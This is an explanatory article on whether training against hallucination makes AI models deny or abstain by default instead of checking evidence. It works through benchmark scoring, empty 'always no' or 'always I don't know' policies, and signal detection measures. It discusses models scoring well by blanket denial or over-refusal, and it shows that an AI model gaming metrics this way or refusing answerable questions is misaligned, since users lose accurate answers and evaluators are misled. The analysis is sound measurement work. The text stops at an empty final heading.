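# Does training against hallucination teach AI models to say no?

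## What is the difference between denying something and checking it?

In artificial intelligence, hallucination means output that is false or that neither the input nor the facts support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions, including the name of an investment fund supposedly traded in New York. None of the chatbots answered that it did not know. Hallucination is easier to study in vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, because anyone can compare the output with the picture. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, use the term "object hallucination" for descriptions that contain objects absent from the image or inconsistent with it.

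Developers train models to hallucinate less, then test them. The usual tests include many questions about things that are not there, to which the right answer is "no". A model can score higher on these questions by learning to check the evidence before it answers. It can also score higher by learning to say "no" more often regardless of the evidence, but only checking the evidence makes it more reliable.

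### Two questions about one photograph

If a photograph shows a dog on a lawn and no other animal, "Is there a dog in the picture?" is a basic question, meaning an ordinary question about something that is true. "Is there a cat in the picture?" is a false-premise question, which presupposes or asks about something that is not true, and the right response is a denial or a correction. Test designers often pair the two. VideoHallucer, a test for models that watch video, has 976 such pairs. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) explains that a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly.

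Some false-premise questions assume a falsehood without asking about it, such as "What colour is the cat's collar?" when the cat has no collar. Text-only language models can face similar questions about facts. In an example from Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, a model correctly says that Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize was for 1921 when asked directly, but accepts 1920 when a question assumes that year. Yuan and colleagues wrote 4,004 such questions for the model Llama-2-13b, using only facts it had already recalled correctly when asked directly. It answered 24.3% of them correctly, so it usually failed to check the question against what it knew.

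A yes/no question has four possible outcomes. Two are correct: "yes" to the dog and "no" to the cat. Saying "yes" to the cat is a fabrication. Saying "no" to the dog is a false denial, which some papers call an omission. Li and colleagues built a test called POPE out of questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. One version has 3,000 questions about 500 photographs, with the absent objects picked at random. The percentages they published for two early models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, work out to these counts:

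| Outcome | In the dog photograph | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes | "Yes" to the dog | 1,497 | 1,409 |
| False denial | "No" to the dog | 3 | 91 |
| Fabrication | "Yes" to the cat | 1,364 | 247 |
| Correct no | "No" to the cat | 136 | 1,253 |

LLaVA missed only three of the 1,500 objects that were there, because it answered "yes" to about 95% of all the questions. Its overall accuracy was 54%, slightly better than chance. InstructBLIP made thirty times as many false denials but was much more accurate, with 89% of its answers correct. Neither the number of false denials nor the number of fabrications means much without the other. A model that answered "no" to 95% of the questions would make hardly any fabrications, and a test that counted only fabrications would rank it near the top.

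### "No" and "I don't know"

Outside a strict yes/no test, a model can also abstain, or decline to answer. If it is asked the name of the dog in the photograph, "I can't tell" is the right response, because nobody could know the name from the picture. *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of questions about pictures and separates the 3,002 that have a false premise from the 1,590 that lack sufficient context, meaning that they can't be answered from the picture. A model that declines a question it could have answered correctly commits a false abstention, usually called over-refusal in the literature. "I don't know" is a false abstention when the model is asked whether the photograph shows a dog, and also when it is asked about a cat, if it could have made out that there was none.

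A model that says "There is no dog" is making a claim about the world. If the dog is there, the claim is false and, strictly speaking, a hallucination. A model that abstains by saying "I don't know" also withholds a "yes", but it makes no claim about the dog. Kalai and colleagues quote an OpenAI ranking that puts a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. They also describe a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so a false denial loses a point and a false abstention scores 0.

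How much harm an answer does depends on the setting, as Kalai and colleagues stress. A made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. If a model is asked whether an X-ray shows a fracture and answers "I can't tell", the doctor looks at the image again, whereas a false "no" gives the doctor a reason to stop looking. But abstaining can be the more harmful habit if a model declines so often that people stop asking it.

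Published figures sometimes count denial as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as refusal to answer but lists refuting the query among the ways a model may express it. The instructions for the automatic judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on unanswerable questions, likewise count "pointing out the issues in the user's questions" as abstention. By that rule, a model that replies "Einstein's prize was for 1921, not 1920" has abstained, even though it has given a definite answer. A reported rise in abstention may therefore include many denials.

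### How to tell whether a model looked

A correct "no" to the cat question doesn't show whether the model checked the picture or says "no" by default. We can find out by adding a cat to the lawn in the picture and asking the same question again. A model that checks the picture will switch to "yes", while one that says "no" by default will repeat it, which means its first answer was right only by luck. An answer's dependence on the evidence given is called grounding.

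The crudest change is to remove the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. The paper argues that if a system's outputs don't meaningfully change when the image is removed, the system is by definition not grounding its reasoning in the image.

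Smaller edits to an image are a stricter test. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that does part of its reasoning in internal representations instead of words. The researchers altered the image but kept the question the same. When they changed a colour, the correct answer changed in 86% of the 512 pairs of images, but the model's answer changed in fewer than 6%.

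Sensitivity to the picture as a whole may still be too weak a standard, because a model might react to the lawn and ignore the dog. *Evidence-RL* (2026) therefore defines grounding narrowly, as dependence on the particular part of the image that supports the answer. Its researchers blot out one region inside the model by replacing the region's representation with an average of its neighbours. Then they compute how far the answer loses support:

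support drop = log P(answer | whole image, question) − log P(answer | image without the region, question)

If removing the dog from an image lowers support for "yes, there is a dog" much more than removing other regions of equal size, such as a patch of grass, the answer depends on the dog.

Denials are harder to test with this method. No single region of a picture holds the evidence for "there is no cat", so the tester has nothing to blot out and must add a cat or find another picture. *VidHalluc* (2024), a test for video models, uses pairs of real clips that are close in meaning but look different. A grounded answer can also be wrong. A model that answers "yes, a cat" when a fox walks onto the lawn has responded to the evidence but misread it.

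### What the training consists of

Fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers give the model example questions with the responses they want and adjust it until it responds similarly. For questions with false premises, they want the model to deny or correct the premise. Wang and colleagues included 2,698 such questions among the 7,140 examples in HaloQuest's training set. For questions beyond the model's knowledge, developers want it to say "I don't know". One recipe in the survey by Wen and colleagues replaces the model's own wrong or uncertain answers with that phrase. Some training sets make the correct response depend on the evidence. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, 2026) pairs each question with its proper image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trains the model to decline unless the image is the proper one.

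Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better answer in each pair more likely. A common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Wen and colleagues describe work in which the pairs favour answering when the model can answer correctly and declining when it can't, partly to undo excess caution from earlier fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule grades them. The rule can penalise wrong answers and give abstention a score between those for wrong and correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewards "I don't know" and finds that the size of the reward controls a trade-off between accuracy and fewer wrong answers.

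Another family of methods, often called decoding methods, leaves the trained model as it is and intervenes only while it generates an answer. For example, Yuan and colleagues restrain about 1% of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, because those heads disturb its recall when a question contains a falsehood. Researchers still score these methods and training methods on the same tests and report the results together. *VADER* (2026), a method that needs no training, reached 72.60% on a video test called EventHallusion, compared with 63.33% and 67.97% for two training methods applied to the same underlying model. A change in yes and no answers under a decoding method can show how the tests respond to such a shift, but it isn't evidence about what training does.

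### Overshoot or correction

The central worry about this training is that it teaches models to deny things instead of checking them. But if a model said "yes" too often beforehand, a shift towards "no" may simply correct that. Three of the five vision-language models that Li and colleagues tested on POPE answered "yes" between 95% and 100% of the time, when half the correct answers were "no". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-1.5, a successor to the LLaVA in the table above, answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three other tests where the correct answers were split roughly evenly. Part of the habit seems to come from the language side of these systems, since *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (Liu, Deng and Zach, 2025) still found a high share of "yes" answers when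 POPE questions were asked without any image.

Models don't all start with the same bias, though. *H-POPE* (2024), which extends POPE to the attributes of objects, found that models lean towards "yes" when asked whether an object exists and, in most cases, towards "no" when asked about its attributes. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate bias towards "no" in every text-only model it covers. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Training that pushes models towards "no" could therefore reduce bias in some and increase it in others.

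In two experiments, methods applied at generation time corrected the share of "yes" answers and usually improved performance. Liu and colleagues brought the share closer to one half and raised accuracy by 4.82% on average. Chan and colleagues shifted the model's attention away from the fixed text at the start of its input and towards the picture and the question. This lowered the share of "yes" answers on all six of their tests and improved performance on five. Performance did not improve on the sixth, MME, which includes questions about whether a picture shows a given landmark or film.

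Suppose training has made a model say "no" more often. Its answers about the cat don't show whether it is checking the image or just denying more, because either would turn a wrong "yes" into a right "no". Its answers about the dog are more informative, since a model that denies everything will miss dogs that are there. But even these answers need careful interpretation, because a model that starts out saying "yes" to nearly everything can miss a few more dogs, report far fewer cats that aren't there, and become far more accurate without seeing any better.

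## What would a model that always said no score on hallucination tests?

A program could ignore every picture and question and always answer "no", or always answer "I don't know". Either would be an empty policy, meaning that its answers carry no information about the case being tested. A real model could get the same scores without checking anything. These scores follow from each test's rules, so we can work them out without an experiment. They range from full marks to the lowest possible mark.

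### Half yes, half no

Half the questions in POPE, the yes/no test about photographs, are about objects that aren't in the photograph. Li and colleagues made one version that picks these objects at random and two that are harder. The "popular" version uses the most common objects in the whole photo collection, and the "adversarial" version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, so a photograph of a laptop might come with a question about a missing keyboard.

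Always answering "no" gets every absent object right and every present object wrong, so its accuracy is 50% in all three versions of the test. The accuracy of real models falls as the absent objects become more plausible. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, fell from 89% in the random version to 81% in the popular one and 74% in the adversarial one. LLaVA scored only 51% in the adversarial version. When Li and colleagues labelled the objects with an automatic tool instead of using human labels, LLaVA scored 49.77%, slightly worse than always answering "no".

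Li and colleagues use a different main score, called F1, which combines two quantities. Recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always said "no" would never correctly say "yes", so its recall would be 0 and, by the usual convention, so would its F1. A model that always said "yes" would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.67. MultiModal-GPT, one of the five models, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions and got exactly that score. MiniGPT-4, which gave both answers, got 71.37 in the adversarial version, less than five points higher. A model can therefore get a respectable-looking F1 by always saying "yes" but not by always saying "no", although neither involves looking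 at the picture.

The scoring program looks for a "yes" or a "no", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that answers with neither word may distort the results. If such answers count as wrong, a model that always said "I don't know" would score 0%.

POPE was partly a response to the weaknesses of an older measure called CHAIR, for which a model describes a picture in its own words. One form of CHAIR is the share of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the picture. A model that described every photograph as "a picture" would get a perfect 0%. Real models can also score better by writing shorter descriptions. When Li and colleagues changed the wording of the request, MultiModal-GPT's descriptions became almost four times as long, and the share that mentioned an absent object rose from 15% to 36%.

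### Questions in pairs

VideoHallucer, the test made of paired questions about videos, is harder to score well on by always giving the same answer. *VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the pairs into five groups of about 200. The first three cover objects and their relations, the order or length of events, and small details that differ between two very similar clips. For the fourth, the researchers cut the final steps out of instructional videos and asked about them. Those steps are a real part of the task, so a model that relies on general knowledge instead of the video will wrongly answer "yes". In the fifth, the false-premise questions contain claims that are both untrue in the world and absent from the video.

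Wang and colleagues gave credit only when a model answered both questions in a pair correctly, because they thought that resisting hallucination better should not make a model worse at basic questions. A model that always said "no" would score 0% on the basic questions, 100% on the false-premise questions and 0% on the pairs. Human volunteers scored 90%, 88.8% and 85%, so always saying "no" would beat them by 11 points on the false-premise questions alone. GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, scored 75.1%, 74.2% and 53.3%.

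Tossing a coin for each question would get a quarter of the pairs right on average. Nine of the 17 models in the study's main results did worse than that. Most of them answered "yes" far too often, so they did well on the basic questions but failed the questions paired with them.

### What half a pair hides

Ranking models by false-premise questions alone gives a different order from ranking them by pairs. Among the 15 open models that Wang and colleagues tested, the smaller version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO comes first on false-premise questions, with 60.9%, but fifth on pairs, with 32.0%. The best open model on pairs is PLLaVA-34B, with 45%, although it answered only 50.8% of the false-premise questions correctly. Models with similar false-premise scores can also differ widely on pairs. VideoChat2 and LLaMA-VID got 25.8% and 26.6% of the false-premise questions right, but 7.8% and 21% of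 the pairs. VideoChat2 tended to answer "no" and got fewer than a third of the basic questions right.

If a model correctly answers a share *b* of the basic questions and a share *h* of the false-premise questions, its pair score is at most the smaller of *b* and *h*. It is at least *b* + *h* − 1, or zero if that sum is negative. A reader who knows only that *h* is 78% can therefore tell only that the pair score is between 0% and 78%.

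A recent paper leaves its readers in this position for some of its models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, found that video models tend to fix their attention on one position in the video, whatever it shows. Their remedy spreads attention over the other frames while the model generates its answer, so it involves no training. They tested it on VideoHallucer with four models but reported two different scores:

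| Model | Score reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Pairs | 27.12% | 32.40% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | Pairs | 16.90% | 31.78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | False-premise questions only | 75.50% | 77.75% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | False-premise questions only | 75.77% | 79.51% |

A model that always said no would score 0% in the first two rows and 100% in the last two. Liu and colleagues label the change and explain that the false-premise questions test more directly whether a model can reject hallucinated content. They do, but they can't distinguish a model that rejects false content from one that rejects everything. The gains for the two Qwen models are about 22 and 37 extra correct denials out of 976 questions. If the models also denied that many more true things, they became no better at telling true from false.

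Both Qwen models also improved slightly on MVBench, a test of general video understanding, which would be surprising if they had started denying everything. But they could easily have shifted slightly towards "no" and still improved, and the scores on the basic questions would have shown whether they did.

### When declining is always right

Some tests reward "I don't know" as much as the false-premise half of VideoHallucer rewards "no". *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) gave three OpenAI models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and left the space for supporting evidence empty. Models were supposed to abstain when they had no evidence, so any answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one. A model that always said "no" would therefore score 0%, while one that always said "I don't know" would score 100%.

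The models scored 0% when nobody told them to abstain. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and the older GPT-3.5-turbo scored 62%. Hintsanen also tried an external filter that blocks an answer if the model's responses vary too much or have too little support in the supplied text. This raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score to 100%. These figures are good evidence about whether a model or filter can withhold answers, which is how Hintsanen presents them, but they don't measure whether it would answer when it should.

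Only 10 of the 50 questions in Hintsanen's other test have answers, so a model that always said "I don't know" would score 80% accuracy with no hallucinations. That beats all three tested models without the instruction or filter, which scored between 50% and 70%, and equals or beats two of the three with the filter alone. Combining the instruction and filter did better, at 96% to 98%. Hintsanen reports the answerable questions separately, and the model that always said "I don't know" would get 0 out of 10 on them. The combined method made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline one of those ten questions.

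### A penalty for wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual knowledge with open questions, so a model can't get half of them right by repeating one word. An AI agent wrote the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a number. Models must answer from memory and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

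If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in those four classes, the three main scores are:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't correct. It measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so a model that knows a great deal can still have a high rate. The index, which runs from −100 to 100, is a net score like the one Kalai and colleagues describe. Partial answers and abstentions both count as 0.

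If the grader marks "no" as incorrect because it isn't a date or a number, a model that always says "no" has a hallucination rate of 100% and an index of −100. That is much worse than a model that always says "I don't know", which has an accuracy of 0%, a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0.

A model that never answered would score 0 on the index, which was a very good result when the test came out. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would have come fourth out of the 36 models they tested. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out at about the same time, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have beaten the other 36.

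The formulas show why so many models fell below zero. With accuracy and hallucination rate written as fractions, they combine into:

index = 100 × [accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)]

A model with 39% accuracy scores zero on the index if its hallucination rate is about 64%. Grok 4 had almost exactly those figures and scored just above zero. GPT-5 had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 81%, so its index is about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku's index works out to about −6 despite a hallucination rate of only 26%, because it answered just 16% of the questions correctly.

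None of the models tested came close to declining every question. The lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. Jackson and colleagues still list the good score for always declining as a limitation, and suggest that a later version of the test might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that always declined would still score 0, but more of the models that try to answer would score above 0.

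Models have since improved enough that this is mostly no longer a problem for the index. The current version, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an index of 67 (now called the "Net Score") and an accuracy of 79%. A model that always said no would still score 0, far below the leading score.

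On hallucination rate, however, no model can beat one that always declines to answer. The lowest rates listed are 4% for two Gemini 4 models and 8% for LFM3-1.7B. LFM3-1.7B is tiny by current standards. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), its compressed version fits in about 1 GB of memory. Since Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with model size, its low rate most likely comes from declining often, not from knowing a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, with 79% accuracy, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it failed to get right, which gives it a rather high hallucination rate.

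The hallucination rate also counts toward a widely used overall ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would get the full 5%, about half of what Claude Fable 5.2 gets from both parts. Under these weights, a model scores higher on this test than one that always declines only if its hallucination rate is less than twice its accuracy.

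### Similar knowledge, different hallucination rates

Real models that abstain at different rates show the same effect in a milder form. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of people, places, works and other entities picked at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each overview was supposed to include three particular facts. An automatic filter sorted the responses into abstentions, responses that matched the entity's description ("aligned") and responses that didn't ("hallucinated"). A second check then looked for the three facts in the aligned responses.

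Two small models had exactly the same share of aligned responses:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 38.80% | 38.80% |
| Hallucinated | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Abstained | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of attempts | 43.64% | 60.21% |

Robertson and colleagues take the equal alignment to mean that the models have equally broad knowledge. Llama's hallucination rate is about half of Gemma's because Llama abstained where Gemma made something up. The benchmark's own hallucination rate leaves abstentions out of the total, which narrows the gap from 29 points to 17.

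The benchmark's accuracy score also depends on abstention, because an abstention earns one of the three points available for each question. A model that always abstained would score about 33%, which is higher than six of the 25 models scored. Llama scored 28.89% and Gemma 19.54%, although they got almost the same share of facts wrong in their aligned responses. Without the credit for abstaining, both would have scored between 18% and 19%.

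However, if Llama had known the same things as Gemma and declined 31% of the questions at random, it would have lost about 31% of its aligned responses, and it lost none. Either it declined mainly when it didn't recognise the entity, which is what a user would want, or it knew more than Gemma. We can't tell which from the overall rates, and the filter agreed with human judges only 78% to 79% of the time.

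### Which scores an empty policy can win

The following scores assume that a grader marks "no" or "I don't know" as wrong wherever the test has no place for it:

| Test and score | Always "no" | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, accuracy | 50% | 0% |
| POPE, F1 | 0 | 0 |
| VideoHallucer, false-premise questions only | 100% | 0% |
| VideoHallucer, pairs | 0% | 0% |
| Hintsanen's 100 questions without evidence | 0% | 100% |
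| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 100% | 0% |
| AA-Omniscience, index | −100 | 0 |

A model that gives the same response to every question can get a perfect score if the test counts only one kind of mistake and that response never makes it. Always saying no avoids claiming that something absent is present, and always declining to answer avoids saying anything false. KGHaluBench calculates its hallucination rate by dividing by the number of attempted answers, so a model that never answers has an undefined rate (zero divided by zero) instead of a perfect one. A model can still improve its rate by answering only the easiest questions.

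A model that always said no couldn't do well on metrics that also require it to get true cases right, such as F1 or accuracy on pairs. It would get 50% on a balanced yes/no test, so another model would have to score above 50% to beat it. If wrong answers are penalized, a model that never answers would beat models that are wrong more often than right, so its rank would depend on which models it was compared with.

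Even the pair score can rise without any improvement in checking. A model that says "yes" to everything gets 0% of the pairs right. If it switches to guessing at random, it gets about 25% without using the videos. Giving no credit for always saying "yes" or always saying "no" is therefore only a first test of a score. Telling a change in answer bias from better judgement takes other measures.

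## How can a change in answer bias be told from better judgement?

Answer bias is a tendency towards one response whatever the evidence. Discrimination is how well a model's answers separate what is true from what is false. A model that used to say "yes" to everything and now guesses has lost an answer bias without gaining any discrimination. A single accuracy figure mixes the two. Researchers have several ways to distinguish them, and the simplest need only a count of the answers.

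### Counting the yeses

The yes ratio is the share of questions that a model answers with "yes". The right share is 50% on a balanced test like POPE, but other tests have other mixes. *HallusionBench* (2023), a test of yes/no questions about images, therefore compares the number of "yes" answers with the number there should have been:

yes percentage difference = ("yes" answers given − questions whose right answer is "yes") / all questions

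The ideal is 0. On a balanced test, always saying "yes" gives +0.5 and always saying "no" gives −0.5. The same paper introduced the false-positive ratio, which covers only the mistakes:

false-positive ratio = wrong "yes" answers / all wrong answers

The ideal ratio is 0.5, which means wrong yeses and wrong noes are equally common. Wang and colleagues report both measures for VideoHallucer. VideoChatGPT leaned strongly towards "yes", with a difference of +0.40 and a ratio of 0.89. GPT-4o (−0.02 and 0.43) and the human volunteers (+0.02 and 0.42) hardly leaned either way. Later tests have adopted both measures, including *EmotionHallucer* (2025), which covers hallucinations about emotions.

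VideoChat2 had a difference of −0.24 and a ratio of 0.15, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a tendency to answer "no". But at least part of this apparent tendency is a failure to give a yes/no answer. A difference of −0.24 means that the model said "yes" to about 26% of all questions. It said "yes" to 29.7% of the basic ones, so it must have said "yes" to about 22% of the false-premise ones. It correctly said "no" to another 25.8% of the false-premise questions. The scoring program recognised neither "yes" nor "no" in its answers to the rest, which were about half.

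Neither the yes percentage difference nor the false-positive ratio can show that a model has become better at its task. Answering every question by coin toss gives a difference of about 0 and a ratio of about 0.5, which are the ideal values.

### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory measures bias and discrimination separately, starting from two rates. The hit rate, H, is how often the model answers "yes" to true items, such as the dog that is on the lawn. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often it answers "yes" to false items, such as the cat that isn't there.

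The theory assumes that every question gives the model some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the model says "yes" when this amount passes a threshold. True items give more evidence on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. If the evidence in both groups follows a bell curve of the same width, we can work out both from H and F:

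d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A negative c means a lean towards "yes" and a positive c a lean towards "no". Youden's J is a simpler measure of discrimination that needs no bell curves:

J = H − F

J is 0 if a model says "yes" equally often to true and false items, and 1 if it never makes a mistake.

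Suppose a model says "yes" to 90% of true items and 50% of false ones. After training against hallucination, it says "yes" to 50% and 10%. The last column shows a different model that is better grounded:

| | Before training | After training | Better grounded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic accuracy (H) | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| False-premise accuracy (1 − F) | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 70% | 70% | 90% |
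| Yes percentage difference | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| False-positive ratio | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| d' | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| c | −0.64 | +0.64 | 0 |
| J | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Training raised false-premise accuracy by 40 points, to the level of the better grounded model, but basic accuracy fell by 40 points, and d' and J didn't change. The model tells true from false exactly as well as before and has only raised its threshold for saying "yes". If every answer is a "yes" or a "no", J also equals the lowest pair score possible with those two accuracies.

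Real models can differ in much the same way. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) includes a task in which models say whether a video showed a moment of contact that some versions leave out. Gemini 2.5 Pro said "yes" to 83% of the complete videos and 67% of those without the contact, while Qwen2.5-72B said "yes" to 57% and 37%. Qwen was therefore right about the incomplete videos almost twice as often, 63% against 33%. Both models have a d' of 0.51, but Gemini's c is −0.70 and Qwen's is +0.08. Gemini reports the missing contact more often because it says "yes" more readily, not because it is worse at telling the videos apart.

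*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists both kinds of failure among the possible causes of a hallucination, and they need different remedies.

### When a new threshold looks like progress

In the worked example, the threshold started too low and ended too high by the same amount, so accuracy on a balanced test stayed at 70%. If training had stopped halfway, with c at 0, the model would have said "yes" to 74% of true items and 26% of false ones. Accuracy would have risen to 74% and J to 0.48, but d' would still have been 1.28. So a rise in J or in balanced accuracy doesn't prove better discrimination either, although the model does become more useful.

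The mix of questions on a test can make a shift in answer bias look like a much larger improvement. With four false-premise questions for every basic one, the example model's accuracy would rise from 58% to 82%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model judges damage to buildings, warns about the opposite shift. If a test contains many unsafe buildings, a model that becomes more likely to call buildings unsafe can improve its accuracy and F1 while its discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

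In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately shifted models' criterion, meaning how readily they say "yes". They asked models whether an action made sense, such as using a humidifier in a dangerously wet room, and then asked about the same action in a very dry room. To make a model readier to say "yes", they added a fixed pattern to its internal activity, then trained the original model to imitate the altered one. In four models from three developers, this training moved the criterion without significantly changing discrimination, the ability to tell when an action makes sense. On other tests, accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for models that had been too ready to act. Training on the correct answers instead improved discrimination and also moved the criterion. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether training improved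 discrimination or only moved the criterion.

The criterion is also ambiguous. A model may say "no" because it demands strong evidence, or because it favours the word "no" however the question is put. To separate these, Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means going ahead. Four of the 16 models strongly preferred the word "no", and their threshold was almost neutral once this was taken into account. The other 12 remained cautious. A reversed question would also work for the photograph of the lawn. If asked "Is the lawn free of cats?", a model that favours the word "no" will tend to say "no", which now means that there is a cat.

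Dong and colleagues also point out that c depends on which examples a test includes, so values from different tests aren't comparable. Even its sign depends on what the researchers count as a "yes". Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, count refusing an unsafe request as a hit, so in their study a lower c means more refusals. They gave 13 models different standing instructions and found that c averaged 0.553 under instructions to answer directly and 0.302 under instructions to refuse. It was lower under the instructions to refuse in every model. Some instructions also changed d', by up to about 0.2, but the direction varied from model to model. The newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each per condition, so the evidence comes mostly from the ten open models.

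### When the bell curves have different widths

The formula for d' assumes that the evidence varies equally for true and false items. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested a similar assumption on three language models answering factual questions. The evidence was the probability a model gave its own answer, and its spread was wider for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions. In the two models trained to follow instructions, the narrower spread was typically 0.5 to 0.65 times the wider one.

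Such a ratio can create an improvement out of nothing. Suppose it is 0.6 for the model in the worked example, with true items having the wider spread. It starts at the same 90% and 50%. If it raises its threshold until it says "yes" to only 10% of false items, it will still say "yes" to 70% of true ones, not 50%. The usual formula then gives a d' of 1.79, up from 1.28, and J rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Nothing has changed except the threshold. A version of the measure for unequal widths, called d<sub>a</sub>, puts the ratio *s* into the formula:

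d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* × z(F)]

It gives 1.55 both before and after. But nobody can work out *s* from a single pair of H and F values.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this problem by plotting H against F for every possible threshold. If the model gives a probability for "yes", a researcher can set the threshold at 10%, 20% and so on, and record H and F each time. A change in bias moves the model along its curve, while better discrimination lifts the curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets more support than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, whatever the shape of the evidence distributions. AUC does not depend on the threshold the model actually uses, so researchers still have to report either H and F or c.

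The choice of measure can change a ranking. Cacioli compares Mistral-7B with Llama-3-8B and concludes that Mistral discriminates better, with a d<sub>a</sub> of 1.97 against 1.39. But in the same paper Llama has the higher AUC, at 0.773 against 0.713. He advises caution about Mistral's d<sub>a</sub> because too few answers fell into some of the bands used to fit the curves. Drawing a curve through a few points also tends to underestimate the area beneath it. I wouldn't be confident about either ranking without seeing the curves.

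d' also becomes unstable when rates are extreme. LLaVA, which said "yes" to almost everything on POPE, had a hit rate of 99.8% and a false-alarm rate of 90.9%. Its J is only 0.09, but its d' is 1.54, higher than in the worked example. That d' depends heavily on the fact that LLaVA missed only three objects. With ten misses, it would have been 1.14, and with none, the formula would have given infinity. To avoid infinities, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses a standard correction, adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before computing the rates. With this correction and no misses, LLaVA's d' would be about 2.07. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had the same problem. Its hit rates were at the maximum, so d' and c both depended on the false-alarm rate alone and couldn't separate discrimination from bias.

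### Worse than guessing

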